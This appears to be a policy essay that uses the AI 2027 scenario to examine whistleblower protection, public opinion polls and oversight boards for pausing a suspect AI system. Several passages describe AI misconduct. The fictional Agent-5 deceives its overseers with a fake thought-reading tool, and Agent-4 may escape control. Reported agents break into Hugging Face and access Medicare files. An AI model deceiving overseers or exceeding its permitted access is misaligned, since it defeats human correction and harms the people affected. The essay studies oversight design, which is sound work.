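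Gitau and colleagues worry most about the phrase "appropriately respond," which nobody has defined. To report a danger under the bill, an insider may have to show that the company failed to do this. A company that offered a compromise like the one OpenBrain's chief executive suggests in *AI 2027* could tell a court that it had responded, and that the employee therefore had no protection.

Congress may also replace the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would turn frontier safety laws like California's into federal ones. If both bills passed, Grassley's bill would cover an employee who reported a breach of the new federal rules.

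### The leaked memo, and a classified version of it

If the leaker in *AI 2027* was an alignment researcher with a California employment contract, she would almost certainly be a covered employee. The failed tests and monitoring alarms would arguably give her reasonable cause to believe that Agent-4 might escape the company's control. She could have taken the memo to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law lists newspapers as a recipient, so neither would protect her for giving it to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain could probably fire her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

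Grassley's bill wouldn't help her because it doesn't protect public disclosure. The EU directive might protect a disclosure like hers if the danger were imminent. But the AI Act largely exempts models that a company hasn't yet put on the market, and Agent-4 never leaves OpenBrain.

In the story, public anger helps push the White House into creating the Oversight Committee. A lawful report to the Attorney General would have stayed confidential, so it would not have caused that anger, and it might never have left the office in Sacramento. But it could have reached an official some weeks before the newspaper story did, without showing Beijing what Agent-4 can do.

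Much of this changes if the government classifies the project. Giving classified documents to a newspaper can be a federal crime, and none of these laws permits it. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU directive does not affect national rules on classified information.

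The researcher could still go to Congress in some cases. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two statutes that protect contractors' employees who tell members of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Neither applies to the intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate channels through inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the "substantial and specific" standard suits AI, because experts disagree widely about how likely a given harm is and when it would happen.

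Employees may also not know what they are allowed to say. An inspector general found that the National Security Agency's non-disclosure agreements lacked provisions on whistleblower rights, and the administration was considering a standard agreement for the whole government (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). Someone who signs an agreement without those provisions may think it forbids a report that the law allows.

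An executive order of 20 November 2026 adds to the uncertainty. It requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold what the White House considers privileged. The order doesn't mention employees or change the whistleblower statutes. But if Congress questioned a company like OpenBrain about a suspect model, the White House would know at once and could limit the answer.

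### How long two warnings took

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Better whistleblower protection would probably have made no difference in that first week, because OpenAI's staff apparently didn't yet know that the agents were theirs.

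The other delay was much longer, at 84 days. An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The dates don't show how much of that time OpenAI took to discover the access and how much it took to tell the government. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, and a legal deadline could speed up notification.

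SB 53 sets such a deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage to have occurred. A break-in that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under that wording, it isn't clear that either incident had to be reported.

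Fifteen days could also be too long. By the time the committee meets in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is making about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress every fifteen days. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal that would give large AI suppliers 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about an acute national security risk. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform two congressional committees. Congress could wait up to ten days to hear of the risk, although the Pentagon would know much sooner.

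Governments have managed much shorter delays. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. According to a declassified CIA report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, the average delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one hour in the system's first year. A similar channel for dangerous AI capabilities would be worth having, but it would not have shortened the week that OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents.

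### Insiders in other industries

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent). In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported that, as a result, they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

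Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where a federal law often gives insiders a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers a reward.

These figures only include frauds that came to light, so they can't show how many employees saw something and kept quiet. Fraud also leaves accounts and invoices for investigators to check, while an AI researcher may have little more than odd test results. I expect AI insiders to find it harder to prove their case, though fewer outsiders could find the problem without them.

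Whistleblower protection can also be narrower than its sponsors intended. Gitau and colleagues recall that senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley wrote such protection into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, and later objected to how the Labor Department applied it. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010. Outside evaluators of AI models would face a similar problem under Grassley's current bill.

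### False alarms, leaks and retaliation

Stronger protection would produce more false alarms. A company with thousands of employees will usually have somebody who thinks its latest model is dangerous, and officials who receive many mistaken warnings may stop reading them. The usual reply is that a report only starts an investigation. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that staff can report a concern without calling for a pause. This works if the recipient can tell a good report from a bad one. LawAI thinks California's agencies still need access to specialised expertise to do so.

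Disclosures can also help a rival, particularly if they describe a model's abilities or how the company trained it. Confidential channels remove much of this risk, because a researcher who can safely tell an official has less reason to call a reporter. But the official may do nothing, so Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Some leaks would still help competitors, but a researcher could limit the damage by disclosing the evidence of deception and leaving out the technical details.

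The objection about retaliation is harder to answer. Courts mostly act after retaliation has happened, and winning a lawsuit in a few years isn't much comfort to someone whose visa depends on her employer or whose savings are in unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues would have the federal bill cover both visas and unvested equity, and would presume retaliation if the company acted against an employee within 90 days of a report. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but anonymity offers little protection when few people know the secret. OpenBrain's leaders could probably guess which of their ten or so alignment researchers had written a report.

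Legal protection for whistleblowers can help even if it reassures only some of them. One credible report may be enough to alert officials, and a researcher who is already close to speaking up may do so if she expects to recover her lost pay. Protection can therefore make officials more likely to hear about a danger, and to hear about it earlier.

How much a warning helps depends on what the officials can still do. In *AI 2027*, a researcher's warning in March 2027 could reach them while OpenBrain was deciding whether to let its models reason in a form that people can't read. In October, her warning could still help them stop Agent-4, but not recover the stolen weights of Agent-2. By December in the race ending, the officials rely on Agent-5 for advice and would probably ask it whether to believe her.

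## What the public knows and demands

In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo puts pressure on the government mainly by angering the public. Whether that would happen in reality depends on what people know about AI, what they want the government to do, and how much the issue affects their vote. In 2026 most Americans wanted AI to slow down, but very few called it the country's main problem.

### What people know

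Pollsters ask more often about people's use of AI than about their knowledge of it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, while 27 per cent had never used it. YouGov (2026) reported in February that 63 per cent had used AI but only 23 per cent did so regularly. People who use a chatbot learn how well it writes and how often it makes mistakes, but almost nothing about a system that a company runs only in its own datacentres, as OpenBrain runs Agent-4.

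In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) tested whether American adults could recognise six everyday examples of AI, such as spam filters, and 30 per cent recognised all six. The test took place in December 2022, so the figure is probably higher now. But the test was much easier than the questions a pause would raise, such as whether halting an internal system would affect the products people use.

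What people know also limits what they can ask for. The public in *AI 2027* can't demand a halt to Agent-4 before October because it doesn't know Agent-4 exists. Until then, it can only support rules that cover systems companies haven't announced.

### What people prefer, and how the wording matters

Most polls ask about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the detailed figures. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) cover similar questions.

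Some other pollsters ask people whether they agree with a statement. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes one such poll in its collection, *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Others ask people to choose between two approaches, as reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

| Source | Sample and date | What the question offered | Result |
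|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Tech Newsday, on an Economist/YouGov poll | Americans, May 2026 | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Los Angeles Times, on AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Public Citizen, on an Ipsos poll | Americans, March 2026 | Agreement that development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
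| Axios, on a Harris poll | Americans, 2025 | Slow work that is right first time, or faster breakthroughs with mistakes | 77%, 23% |
| Balara, on a Fox News poll | Registered voters, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |

The last two questions produce the largest majorities, partly because few people object to being careful. The Fox question mentions China, the main reason given for proceeding in *AI 2027*, yet only two in ten voters choose speed. But a careful approach can still be fast, so OpenBrain's chief executive could say that his compromise was what those voters wanted.

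Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults for *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* and estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause on AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent support that spring, and Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral wording might explain the difference. Both results are old, but the gap suggests that wording alone can change support for a pause by several points.

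In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pause is a temporary stop, so support for it may depend on whether people hear it described as a delay or a ban.

Support for a pause may also depend on what the country would have to give up. In the AP-NORC poll, according to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. However, surveys that Gallup ran with SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security, found that Americans want their country both to advance in AI and to cooperate with others on it, goals that policymakers may have to choose between.

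Officials would learn more from poll questions that state a policy's downside. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study of regulation, asks whether countries should work together on global problems even if this reduces their sovereignty. A pollster could similarly ask whether people would support halting the most advanced American system for three months if China might catch up in that time.

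### How much it matters to voters

Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and they can name more than one. It interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone on 1–19 July, with a margin of error of four percentage points. The results have no separate category for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", got less than 0.5 per cent. Its highest figure from January to July 2026 was 1 per cent, in April.

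Gallup may have counted some people worried about AI under jobs or "other", but those two categories together came to 5 per cent in July. Even if everyone in them had meant AI, the total would be about a quarter of the 20 per cent in AI 2027.

AI 2027 has 20 per cent of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, after AI has taken a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 and a newspaper has reported that a secret system is out of control. That figure is plausible, because concern can rise quickly. In Gallup's polling, the share naming immigration rose from 10 per cent in January 2026 to 20 per cent in February, then fell to 11 per cent by April. A committee that met within weeks of a leak might face the public at its angriest, but a pause of several months would have to last after most people had turned to other concerns.

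The midterm elections of November 2026 gave mixed evidence on how much AI mattered to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying AI came last among the issues driving votes, at 1 per cent. But according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, an NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against building data centres locally.

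These polls may be consistent with each other, because a voter can call several issues major factors in her vote and still say a different one decided it. Buchanan's figure is closer to what AI 2027 describes, the share of people who put AI first.

Voters took a much clearer position when they voted directly on data centres. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped them. Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that political groups supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

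People can oppose a local data centre without supporting a pause. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near them, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. The people Mills describes worried about electricity bills, water and surveillance. A moratorium on construction would slow the growth of compute if companies couldn't build elsewhere, but OpenBrain could keep running Agent-4 in the data centres it already had.

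### How opinion reaches officials

Elections would come too late to reverse a vote in October 2027, because the next congressional elections are in November 2028, but they can still influence officials who expect voters to punish them. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, told a panel covered by Mills that governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo thought this was because of public resistance but hadn't seen their private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position didn't guarantee re-election.

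Party competition may not add much pressure to slow AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party handles AI better. About three-quarters of Democrats say AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so a Republican administration would face less of this pressure from its own supporters.

Hearings can work faster, and they need only a few determined legislators with the power to call witnesses, rather than a national majority. In *AI 2027*, Congress subpoenas members of the alignment team as well as executives. Such a hearing could establish who knew about the failed tests, and when, before the committee had agreed on its own account.

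Protest also works in the story, when OpenBrain's employees stop the White House from replacing their chief executive. They have an advantage over street protesters because the company needs their work, at least until AI systems can replace them. Letters from employees may influence officials for the same reason.

Officials also think about blame. A member may have to explain herself if she votes to pause and China takes the lead, or if she votes to continue and Agent-4 escapes, particularly after a newspaper has shown that she was warned. The AP-NORC results suggest that officials could overestimate how angry the public would be about losing the lead to China, at least before a rival has moved ahead. But officials fear blame only for damage that people would notice. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nothing visibly goes wrong for a long time, and the members grow more confident.

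A government could also try to satisfy the public without pausing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40 per cent of voters considered regulation extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent. The new committee in *AI 2027* would appear to meet this demand even if it let Agent-4 continue. It might not reassure everybody, since Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 per cent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

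### Does information about risk change minds?

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation. In every group, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

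Hoes and Gilardi's experiments counter the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. They give much less support to the idea that informing people leads them to demand a pause. The experiments measured concern after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show whether the effect lasted for months or would withstand a counterargument about China.

Ordinary polls show a similar ranking. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 73 per cent for the hacking of secure computers. A warning about a deceptive AI system may therefore get more public support if it also explains what the system could do to a bank or a hospital.

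Longer explanations might have more effect than headlines, but there is less evidence about them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no randomly assigned comparison group, so the survey can't show how the same talk would affect the general public.

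### Teaching, deliberation and incident reports

Schools and adult courses could teach people how developers train AI systems, why good test results don't prove that a system has good goals, and what a company can do with a model it hasn't released. Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018, has attracted more than a million people. Its enrolment shows demand for basic teaching, but not whether graduates judge warnings better or are more willing to accept a pause.

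A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to hear from experts on different sides and discuss what to do. The best evidence that such discussions can have lasting effects comes from topics other than AI. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied more than 500 American voters who spent a weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues. About a year later, their voting still differed from that of a control group. But a few hundred participants don't change national opinion unless other people hear about their conclusions and trust them.

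An assembly could still help officials by considering in advance what evidence should be enough to halt internal use of a system, a question that is hard to ask in a short telephone poll. Its answer would give a committee some idea of what informed citizens would accept, though the committee could ignore it.

Public incident reports let voters learn from actual events. California law requires developers to report some incidents to the state, but confidential reports don't inform voters. Even widely reported incidents may not shift opinion much. In Pew's February poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 per cent in AP-NORC's September poll. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and many AI employees called for a slower pace. The polls offered different answer choices, so their results don't rule out a change in opinion, but they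 show no sign of a large one.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war and its effects on people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it, a far larger audience than any report on AI is likely to get. Supporters and opponents of Reagan's nuclear policy both expected the film to affect opinion.

*Before and After The Day After* (Adams, Smith, Salzman and colleagues, 1986) compared national surveys from just before and just after the broadcast of a film about nuclear war, and found hardly any change in views on nuclear policy. Many viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and a shocking film could leave them just as divided about whether to prevent it with more weapons or fewer.

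The film did affect at least one official. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 10 October, more than a month before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. So the film made him more afraid, but it did not by itself make him doubt deterrence.

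Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984 and signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles in 1987. Crediting the film with either would be a mistake, because he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and was also briefed on American war plans in the autumn of 1983. The treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader.

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Officials can take a danger seriously after reading a scenario and still see competition with China as a reason to continue.

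### Does growing use build support for continuing?

People who rely on AI at work or for medical advice may come to oppose anything that could take it away. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists societal dependence and public support among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates both as difficult to reverse. In the poll covered by The Pulse of NH, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. Some people who complain about AI might therefore miss it if officials restricted it.

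So far, though, use has grown while opinion has worsened. A survey that Gallup (2026) conducted with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 think so, although they are more likely than older people to have used AI. Young people also have more reason to fear for their first jobs, so this doesn't show that use causes dislike, but familiarity hasn't been enough to win them over.

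Public opposition to a pause would depend partly on whether it took away systems people already use. The researchers in *AI 2027* want to stop internal use of a system that the public has never had, so nobody outside the company would lose a product. The plan in Barnett's paper would also let people keep using existing systems, because it restricts the training of more dangerous ones. If officials waited until the dangerous system was already running hospitals or offices, people would depend on it and oppose a pause much more strongly.

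### Knowledge before a crisis and anger after it

In *AI 2027*, the public learns everything about Agent-4 at once. Many legislators then say stopping AI is their top priority, but for different reasons, and the public hasn't agreed on exactly what should stop. The White House can therefore respond to the anger with an oversight committee and leave the decision about Agent-4 open.

The public's demands already show some of this vagueness. Mamo said at the event covered by Mills that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. A politician could respond with a data-centre moratorium, job training or a new agency, none of which would halt a suspect system.

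The nuclear freeze movement already had a more specific demand before *The Day After* was broadcast. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check that the other had complied. This gave legislators something definite to vote on, and the House of Representatives passed a version of it in May 1983. But agreeing on a demand was not enough, and the freeze never became government policy.

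A comparable demand for AI might be that a company must stop internal use of any system that appears to deceive its testers until outside evaluators have examined it. People could discuss the drawbacks before a particular company or rival was involved. If a leaked memo then showed that a company hadn't followed the rule, they could ask why, and the company would find it harder to answer with a promise of better oversight.

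Educating the public early would also give opponents time to persuade people that a pause means surrender to China, and party differences could harden before any crisis. One such group, Leading the Future, is a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors. Mills reports that it announced about $100 million in support in August 2025. Nobody has tested whether an informed public would respond more calmly to news of a system like Agent-4. But in the story, the leak and the committee's vote come weeks apart, which leaves very little time to start teaching people what a pause is.

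## Who holds the vote: oversight bodies

After the leak in *AI 2027*, the White House tells an angry public that it has established oversight. Oversight can mean very different arrangements. One body might get test results within the hour and have the authority to switch a system off, while another might meet every quarter, hear from the company's executives and publish recommendations. Five properties matter most for a decision about a pause: who sits on the body, what its members hear and from whom, what they may order, what happens if they do nothing, and whether anyone can overrule them.

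### The fictional committee

OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees sit on the Oversight Committee. Both groups would lose power by slowing down, and the story mentions no other members.

Everyone who warns or reassures the committee seems to work for OpenBrain, and no outside tester has examined Agent-4. In the race ending, Agent-5 later supplies evidence that includes a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

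*AI 2027* does not list the committee's powers. The committee can evidently stop OpenBrain from using a system, but its authority comes from a contract with that company, so it presumably has none over other American companies, let alone DeepCent.

Agent-4 is already at work when the committee first meets. Stopping it takes a majority, so it presumably keeps working if the members split evenly or ask for another month of tests.

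The story also leaves open who could overrule the committee. The President probably could, and the two parties that created the committee by amending their contract can amend it again. OpenBrain's employees also have some informal power, as their protests over the chief executive showed.

### Ten members and their briefings

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group voting by majority can be much more reliable than any of its members, provided each is right more often than not and they judge independently. The independence condition is easy to overlook.

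Suppose there is a right answer about Agent-4, and each of ten members finds it 70 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the probability that exactly k of them are right is (10 choose k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ. Summing this for k from six to ten gives about an 85 per cent chance that a majority is right. If all ten believe the same briefing, and the briefing is right 70 per cent of the time, the committee is also right 70 per cent of the time. The table adds two less favourable cases.

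| How members reach a view | At least six right | 5–5 tie | At least six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 70% of the time | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| All follow one briefing | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Five follow one briefing, five follow another | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time | 17% | 20% | 63% |

The third row is closest to what happens in the story, where two camps present opposite cases. Ties become common, and the default rule decides them. If Agent-4 is dangerous, this committee gets the answer wrong 51 per cent of the time when a tie lets Agent-4 continue, and 9 per cent when a tie stops it. With ten independent members the default matters less, but stopping on a tie still cuts the error from 15 per cent to 5. If the system is safe, however, a committee that stops on a tie will more often halt something harmless.

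The last row shows that if the wish to keep their power makes members slightly more likely to be wrong than right, ten members do worse than one.

A close vote can still be a good guide. If the members are independent and either answer seemed equally likely beforehand, a 6–4 majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. A unanimous committee that relied on one briefing is right only 70 per cent of the time, although the public would find it far more convincing.

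These figures assume that members are equally competent and vote honestly on a question with one right answer. Real officials also weigh the danger of Agent-4 against the danger of losing to China, so they could agree on all the evidence and still vote differently. But the arithmetic suggests putting less effort into the number of seats and more into where members get their information.

### A board that has to approve each step

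Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for a government AGI project address most of the weaknesses of the committee in *AI 2027*, mainly by changing the default. She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

The project would have to stop at checkpoints before and after the main training run, before any internal use, and whenever the team wants to give a model access to more systems, data or compute. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Nuclear regulators already require this kind of argument. In the United States, a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

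Under this rule, Agent-4 could not have started work inside OpenBrain until the board approved it. If a supermajority means seven votes out of ten and the members voted the same way, the 6–4 October vote to continue would have failed, so both endings would begin with Agent-4 switched off.

A supermajority rule would make safe systems wait more often. With ten independent members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, requiring seven votes instead of six cuts mistaken approvals of a dangerous system from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises mistaken refusals of a safe one from 15 per cent to 35 per cent. If all ten members rely on one briefing, the supermajority makes no difference, because they all make the same mistake.

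Oversight bodies need reliable information. Reports of dangerous abilities would go at the same time to the board, the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team, so that no single manager could hold them back. The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help choose how to manage the risk, because people who must defend a plan tend to see less danger in it. The audit team would look for ways the safety methods could fail. A separate intelligence division would judge how close China was, since the people building the system have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. In OpenBrain's case, someone outside the company would have had to check what the two-month gap meant.

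The auditors would work inside the project, so the audit would be less independent than it sounds. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, an official with legal authority to demand records and hear from whistleblowers. She doubts that the government's ordinary auditors have the expertise.

The proposal also sets thresholds in advance, beyond which work must halt until somebody has reduced the risk. Most current tests are too easy for this. They show that a model remains below a worrying level, but not whether it could, for example, guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop harder tests. If nobody can do so in time, she thinks this should itself trigger a pause.

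Because some dangers would arise between meetings, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by instructing one designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't persuade them to refuse. Within an hour, the person who ordered the halt would have to justify it in writing to the compliance and risk teams. A credible concern would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production lines stop work. The President could also order a halt, but staff wouldn't need his agreement to order one themselves. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, because an employee might abuse the power to stop a run to sabotage the project.

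The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee, which advised the American government on atomic energy in 1945. The committee consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and it did not have to follow their advice. A closer model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates its five members from among recognised experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to this board's recommendations but may reject them. The AGI board would need the stronger authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules bind the plants it regulates.

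Even a binding statute doesn't fully settle who can overrule the board. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A President who can remove members between checkpoints may not need to overturn their decision.

Choosing experts is also difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and many people with the right knowledge work for the companies. A more serious problem is that she would let the risk monitoring team use the project's own models for forecasting if the board approved. A misaligned model could then mislead the board as Agent-5 misleads the committee, which would undo much of the benefit of having separate teams.

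She concludes that a safety case for a system much more capable than today's may be impossible with present knowledge. A board that applied her rules strictly would probably have to pause the project, perhaps for a long time. The board would also have to hold to its decision under pressure, and OpenAI has already provided one test of whether a board can.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. On paper, few company boards have had more freedom to act, because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, and OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on the board. Four of the six directors supported the dismissal. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman,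 who resigned from the company the same day.

Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

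The directors lost because the staff and a wealthy partner could move the company's work elsewhere, and the board had no way to stop them. A board in that position can keep its legal authority over a company even as most of the company leaves. No one had legally overruled the directors, and a law firm that later reviewed the events found that they had acted within their discretion, though it thought Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

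Both the board and the staff also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. When the directors acted, they gave the staff very little explanation, which made it easier for employees to side with a chief executive they knew. The board might have found more support if it had published its criteria in advance, though the share sale would still have given employees a reason to oppose it.

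The comparison with a pause has limits. The directors removed a person and did not order anyone to stop using a system, and the law firm concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. In Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project, dissatisfied staff would have no rival American laboratory to join. That would give the board more power, but it would also remove a check on its mistakes.

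### What exists in December 2026

AI companies now work under a growing number of audits, committees and promises of access. Very few of these give an outsider the power to stop a model, though most allow someone to examine it.

| Arrangement | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | Observe and report |
| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Report findings |
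| California SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | No | No | Certify developers' models |
| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | No | No | Register auditors and set rules for them |
| White House Accord | Only the company can | Only the company can | Audits and reports to a board committee |
| Super Intelligence Force | No announced power | No announced power | Review and recommend |
| European Commission | No express power | Yes, in the EU | Test, fine, restrict or withdraw |

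Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to using them in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. However, a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator that can penalise the bank, while an evaluator who works by agreement with the company can warn it and perhaps the public, but the company can carry on.

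Audits have the same limitation. An auditor under Illinois's SB 315 can find that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, but somebody else has to act on the finding. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify models, and developers that chose certification would gain some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their independence. This could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not give anyone the power to order a pause.

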